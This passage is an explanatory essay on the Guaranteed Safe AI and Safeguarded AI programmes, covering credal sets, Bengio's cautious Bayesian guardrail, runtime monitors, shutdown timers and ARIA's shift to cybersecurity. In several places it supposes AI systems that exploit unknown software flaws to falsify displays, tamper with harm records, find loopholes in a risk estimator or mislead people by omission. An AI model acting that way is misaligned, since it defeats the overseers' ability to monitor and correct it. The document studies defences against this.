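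Recent mathematics also addresses how an agent can learn which credal set is right. Kosoy gives an algorithm for repeated one-off decisions. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day without knowing how drivers will split between the beach and the cinema, although the total number of drivers is steady on average. The algorithm's average shortfall, compared with the best setting for the worst driver behavior the model allows, shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of days. A hundred times as many days makes it about ten times smaller.

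Appel and Kosoy extend this to tasks with several steps. Their bound implies that doubling the number of states requires about eight times as many attempts to reach the same average shortfall. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether one that runs in polynomial time could achieve a similar bound. So agents can learn with credal sets in principle, but nobody has shown that this is practical at scale. The learner also improves by making mistakes, which is acceptable for traffic lights but not when a mistake could cause the kind of disaster davidad wants to prevent, so his verifier would need a credal set that is already right.

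### What nobody thought to include

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the plan in a comment on davidad's 2022 post. The hope, as he described it, is that for any unsafe AI, the set contains a model that shows the harm the AI was trying to hide from people. The AI's policy then fails in the worst case, so nobody can prove the theorem about it. The set also has to keep enough ordinary probability that a policy needn't prepare for every freak event that physics allows. Soares described the idea without defending it, and he told davidad that the plan relied heavily on sets that would meet both requirements.

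Whether any model in the set predicts the harm depends on how people build the set. In the previous section's example, the loudspeaker controller can unlock the fire doors with an odd signal. Suppose the set consists of ten rival theories of the concert hall and all their averages. If none of the ten connects the loudspeakers to the doors, none of the averages does either, because averaging theories doesn't add a mechanism that all of them lack.

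The modellers could instead start by allowing everything and add only the restrictions they can justify, as in Kosoy's example of the bits. The set then includes models in which the loudspeakers affect the doors, even if nobody thought of that effect, unless the modellers have ruled it out. A set built this way can cover some unknown unknowns. The danger is that someone adds a restriction that seems too obvious to question, for example that sound equipment only makes sound.

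Kolly and Segerie make a weaker claim for the method, that it helps with known unknowns, which are possibilities people can describe but can't assign a probability to. For example, a model of share prices can include a sudden crisis without assigning it a probability. Their concession about unknown unknowns fits the inequality above, which assumes that reality is in the set and doesn't help anyone check that assumption.

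Data can help decide which models belong in the set. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets, so that the differences between them show how much the world varies. That is better than trusting a single training set, but it is weakest for events that haven't happened in any of them, which is where davidad needs it most.

### Bengio's cautious guardrail

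Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the GSAI paper, would use data and a learning system to choose which theories to guard against. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories, all of which fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee takes a vote, the others may outvote the member who correctly predicts harm. The committee can instead use the highest probability of harm that any member gives, which can't be lower than the true probability, by the same worst-case inequality with the members' theories as the set.

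Their system gives every theory a starting probability, updates it as data come in, and keeps the theories that remain plausible. A threshold sets how improbable a theory can become before the system drops it. To be 99% sure of never dropping the true theory, the threshold has to be less than 1% of that theory's starting probability. If the true theory started at one in a million, the system has to keep some theories with a relative weight of about one in 100 million. If the true theory started at zero, the guarantee doesn't apply.

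Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten levers, in which a reward above a certain size sets off an explosion. There were 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, including the true one, all equally likely at the start. With a threshold close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the player set off few explosions but earned little reward. With a high threshold, explosions were frequent. At thresholds in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the possible rules, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover thresholds above about 0.001, so it applies only to very cautious guardrails.

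One of their cases shows the advantage of keeping several theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish them, so a cautious system keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block tampering the first time an AI tries it.

In 2025 Bengio made this kind of reasoning part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and that could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Such a system might consider many more theories than davidad's modellers, including some that no human would have thought of. But it can only give weight to theories it can represent, and these probably don't include a complete and correct theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest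 that bounds based on partial explanations might make such a theory unnecessary. That would bring their approach closer to credal sets, which can already leave parts of the world undescribed.

A neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, because calculating them exactly takes far too much computation. davidad's verifier can't be made to accept a false bound, but a network's estimate can be wrong, and an agent that keeps proposing actions may come across the cases where it is. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, asking how to make sure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

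## Whether the set can be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful

Modellers who worry that reality lies outside their set of models can widen it. A wider set makes a certificate more likely to be true, but it also includes more models in which policies fail, so fewer policies get a certificate.

Suppose the modellers of the concert hall can't rule out that something missing from their model will push the sound over the limit while the loudspeakers are on. If the lowest upper bound they can justify for the probability of this is one in 10,000 per second, the worst-case risk is about 1% over 100 seconds and 30% over an hour. A verifier that allows a risk of at most 1% would reject any hour-long concert. If they set the bound at one in a million per second, the worst-case risk over an hour is about 0.4% and the concert can go ahead. So they have a reason to prefer one in a million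 even if they have no evidence for it.

### Paralysis

davidad thinks the likeliest failure is paralysis, in which the AI does nothing. This is the kind of failure that his phrase "a flop rather than a catastrophe" describes well, because everyone can see that the verifier has certified nothing useful. The phrase doesn't fit a set that is too narrow and leaves out reality, since a dangerous policy may then pass. The first failure could also lead to the second, because a team that has certified nothing for years will be tempted to tighten its limits.

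Even doing nothing might fail if the specification sets an absolute limit on the risk of disaster, since some models in a wide set contain disasters that happen without the AI. The 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI* suggests instead limiting the risk added compared with doing nothing. This is sensible, but it makes doing nothing the only policy sure to pass.

davidad believes that some ambitious tasks avoid paralysis. His example is robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. He concedes that such tasks may fall short of ending the acute risk period. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explainer was more pessimistic, and doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory, which the commenter considered about the least that a useful AI should manage.

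Joe Collman, who thinks the direction is worth exploring, replied to davidad that even if the AI does act, most ways of keeping catastrophes below some threshold might be highly undesirable, because the specification leaves out much of what people care about. Collman also doubts that penalising any simple quantity, such as the complexity of the AI's side effects, makes a system safe unless the penalty is so extreme that the system would probably do nothing useful. Collman thinks a system can't both help in ways people hadn't considered and be unable to produce harmful output.

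How bad the dilemma is depends on what people are trying to model. Critics and defenders have debated it mainly for software, DNA and human psychology.

### Software

The reader who asked whether the model must include every undiscovered security flaw wanted only a screen that reliably shows what program a computer is running. An AI could falsify the display by exploiting an unknown flaw. Another person proposed rejecting any action that might use such a flaw. The reader agreed that this looked easier than proving that the computer has no flaws, since it would only require proving that a particular action is very unlikely to use one. But the reader still expected no competitive method of this kind soon, and the person who proposed it called how much an AI restricted this way could do "wide open".

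In a later discussion of the GSAI paper, a critic argued that caution would help little, because a model that can't distinguish an attack from ordinary code has to reject all code, and distinguishing them may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. A defender answered that the model only has to predict what matters for the specification. For example, cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without modelling the people who use it.

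However, the cryptographers' proof covers their own protocol, not its effects on other systems. A programmer who commented on Dickson's essay explained that it is feasible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but much harder to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. That proof would need a model of the server, including the bug.

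Omohundro's answer is to change reality to fit the model, by building systems that people can verify. If people have proved that the database server handles every possible request safely, the model can include any request the AI might send and still support a useful certificate. There is evidence that this works on a small scale. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the work was laborious, and it protects only the systems that people have rebuilt.

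### DNA synthesis

People can't redesign the human body in this way. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything dangerous. Dickson thought this would require a whole-body simulation, which would have to cover roughly 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann's test of whether a virus could enter human cells avoids this simulation but rejects some useful gene therapies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a way to allow some of them. Researchers would develop an antibody against each protein the test flags, machines would refuse to make sequences for which no antibody is possible, and a monitoring system would watch for the rest in the environment. Ammann presents this as an illustration and says it is beyond current capabilities.

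The safety of relying on Ammann's cell-entry test depends on how much biologists know. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and mentions recently discovered RNA in the gut whose function nobody knows. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can yet list every way a sequence could do harm, though it doesn't show that the test would fail.

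Omohundro replied that Hatfield-Dodds had misread the proposal. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that an AI can't make the machine produce anything else. That requires a model of the machine, which people can design for the purpose, but not a model of the body. A reader of Dickson's essay similarly complained that it attacked a much broader claim than the one in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. The complaint is fair as far as that paper goes, but the GSAI paper, which Dickson also discusses, proposes bounding the risk from any given sequence.

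A list of permitted sequences works well for a hospital that orders the same few products every week. It is much less useful to a laboratory that wants an AI to design new medicines, because the board would have to judge every new sequence without the help of the proof. Someone could also take permitted fragments from the machine and join them into a forbidden sequence, unless the board had anticipated this.

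### Human psychology

A commenter on Ammann's reply to critics asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. A sound but useless overapproximation is easy to produce by allowing people to do anything in response to anything the AI does. The set would then include a model in which people start a war because a robot installed a solar panel, so the verifier would reject the robot.

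Another commenter tried to make Ammann's proposal that each use of the AI should reveal at most one bit of information usable. The model would include the assumption that fewer than N bits cannot harm anyone, and people would use the AI at most N times. But the commenter found several problems with this. Nobody knows a safe value for N, a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand over a year, and the time or energy the AI takes to answer could carry extra information. Even if these problems were solved, the assumption covers only messages, and an AI can also affect people by changing their surroundings.

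davidad's plan would treat human decisions as highly uncertain in the Knightian sense. But anything useful the AI does will affect what people later decide, and Wei Dai told davidad he couldn't see how the rules would permit those effects while forbidding the AI to spread propaganda. davidad holds that very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals people agreed to in advance. Collman replied that this still allows indirect manipulation, and that an AI can mislead people by leaving things out.

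Ammann largely concedes the case. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It excludes chatbots because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. It also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their behaviour predictable in aggregate. A grid operator can put a reliable range on a city's demand for electricity without knowing when anyone will boil a kettle, as long as people decide more or less independently. If the AI sets the price of electricity and millions of people respond to it, the model has to account for their shared response.

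This narrower scope makes the approach more credible but weakens the case for needing it. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates limit the approach to well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when explaining why it matters. (Hatfield-Dodds adds that these are often different advocates.) Ammann answers that the same workflow could produce many narrow applications, and that some of them, such as secure power grids and water supplies, would limit the damage a hostile person or AI could do. That is a worthwhile aim, but people would still need another way to deal with AI systems that talk.

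### When reality falls outside the set

The plan has further defences in case the set is wrong. A *runtime monitor* compares what happens with what the model predicted, and triggers a fallback if they disagree. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this approximation is, but a monitor could detect if the ball stopped behaving as the simulation predicts and switch to a simpler controller.

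In the *black-box simplex* design, this backup controller also makes verification easier. People first prove which states the backup can recover from. Before each action, the verifier then checks only that the backup could still recover afterwards, which means looking about two steps ahead. It doesn't need to prove that the advanced AI will always behave safely.

Suppose the concert hall's backup controller mutes the loudspeakers, which takes one second, and according to the model, the sound can rise by at most 4 decibels in that time. If the level has to stay below 80, the backup can recover from anything below 76. At 71 decibels the AI may do as it likes for another second, because the level can't go above 75. At 73 the level might reach 77, so the backup takes over.

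Now suppose that an echo missing from the model lets the sound rise by 8 decibels per second. The AI starts at 71 decibels, and the level reaches 79 instead of 75. The monitor detects the error and mutes the loudspeakers as designed, but the sound rises so fast that it can still reach a harmful 87 decibels before they go quiet.

Short deployments give people another chance to catch errors. At the end of each period, the AI shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes each proof easier, but leaves less time to produce the next one. Kolly and Segerie describe training an AI to stop on time by making its reward negative if it runs past its deadline. davidad calls this a shutdown timer, as opposed to a shutdown button. Collman asked whether a time limit also removes any guarantee about what happens afterwards. It does, unless the specification covers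 the state that the AI leaves behind, because a policy that runs for a week can start something that causes damage a year later.

Monitors also miss harm that their sensors don't pick up. If the controller's only sensors are microphones, it can unlock the fire doors without causing a surprising reading. Some harm, such as the release of a virus, is irreversible, so detecting it promptly may not help much.

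The width of the set also affects monitoring. If the model allows the sound to rise by 0 to 50 decibels, almost no observation contradicts it and the monitor rarely triggers. A model that allows only 0 to 4 decibels is more likely to be wrong, but people will discover the error sooner. So a narrow set is more acceptable where the backup can undo mistakes, and the modellers should save their widest limits for harm that nobody can detect or reverse.

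Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" This is right if the guarantee is supposed to be about the world. But the proof shows only that the risk is low if reality is in the set, and a monitor helps to check whether it is. Suppose people are 95% sure that the set contains reality. A better proof would leave the chance of an uncaught error in the set at 5%, but a monitor and backup that catch nine out of ten such errors in time would reduce it to 0.5%.

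So the monitor may contribute more to safety than a few more decimal places in the proof. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's broader complaint about the word "guarantee", because the 95% and the nine out of ten are estimates. In the discussion under Ammann's reply, one researcher who works on GSAI similarly considers "guaranteed safe" a misnomer, because they see the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

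### What the research programme has built

In 2023 Kolly and Segerie published an ambitious timetable. A toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" was among the first projects, planned for the third quarter of that year. Researchers would then apply the same methods to electrical grids. AI companies were to start their own projects by the end of the year and make formal commitments in late 2024 or 2025.

In a later review of the explainer, Segerie judged that the plan was on track politically but not technically. Davidad had built coalitions and won substantial government funding, but Segerie knew of no public Super Mario prototype or anything like it. Mainly for this reason, Segerie did not recommend such approaches to policymakers, arguing that a simple prototype should have been built by then and that it was worth knowing if the prototype wasn't simple. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism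 under Kosoy for half a year replied that neither of them could guess what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called GSAI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the GSAI paper was less than a year old and several funded projects had only just begun. That was a reasonable defence at the time, but ARIA has since changed what those projects are meant to demonstrate.

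In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he stopped the competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the software tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled the planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

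ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives another reason for the change. The applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy dangerous AI than a general chat service, but AI progress had "falsified" the hope that companies might not make such AI openly available. The 2026 edition of the programme's plan adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The change postpones the test that critics most wanted to see, though none of these reasons is that modelling the physical world proved too hard. A firewall is software, which people can build to match the model, so a success would provide little evidence about the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. The first-round projects on physical systems did continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of their processes. This is useful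 groundwork, though ARIA's description doesn't include an AI running a supply chain under a proven bound. ARIA still hopes the programme, which ends in late 2027, will reach physical systems as its tools improve.

davidad himself has moved on. He once gave the Open Agency Architecture only about a 30% chance of working in time. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. He then gave up the directorship, though ARIA lists him as a technical adviser, and in April he started an alignment initiative of his own, as the Center for Humane Technology notes. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes a turn towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and towards coalitions of well-aligned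 AI systems. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, davidad traces part of this to a view he held 14 years earlier and later retracted, that minds are naturally drawn towards certain values.

Davidad now seems to think that AI systems are less likely to need this kind of containment. His change of mind doesn't refute the mathematics or show that nobody can build a good enough set. Critics of the original plan could stand by everything they said about world models and still disagree with him about the need for containment.

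### What AI proof-finding changes

Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would help mainly with proofs, while the hardest work was in modelling and specification. Ammann could already point to fast progress on proofs, with the best score on one benchmark of formal mathematics rising from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems now find machine-checked proofs of results that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Dickson's distinction matters more now because the supply of proofs is no longer the obvious bottleneck.

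Better proof-finding helps with one half of the dilemma, because paralysis can come from a loose bound as well as from a wide set. An AI that finds tighter proofs would rescue policies that fail only because the bound is loose, and would let modellers add more possibilities without making verification hopelessly slow. For physical systems, the 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI* proposes training neural networks to find certificates that are hard to discover but easy to check, such as a function that acts like a measure of distance from danger.

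Proof-finding helps most where AI can also rebuild the system. If an AI writes a server together with a proof that the server handles every request safely, the modellers can safely drop the failures it has ruled out from the set. This is a good argument for ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, but it doesn't apply to things AI can't rebuild in this way, such as biological viruses or voters.

It is less clear how much AI helps with the other half, making sure reality is in the set. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of models, find contradictions and suggest surprising cases that a human expert has missed. An assistant that had read widely about acoustics might well have asked about the echo. But Ammann doesn't want to automate the work fully, since the assistants could make mistakes or be misaligned. There is also no equivalent of the proof checker, which rejects a bad proof in seconds,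 to train them on. Finding out that a model is wrong can take an experiment or an accident.

The 2026 edition seems to recognise this limit. For climate, epidemics and other areas where the causes are uncertain, it aims for models that people can audit more easily, and says that this may mean verifying consistency instead of correctness. That would catch contradictions between parts of a model, but not an echo that every part leaves out.
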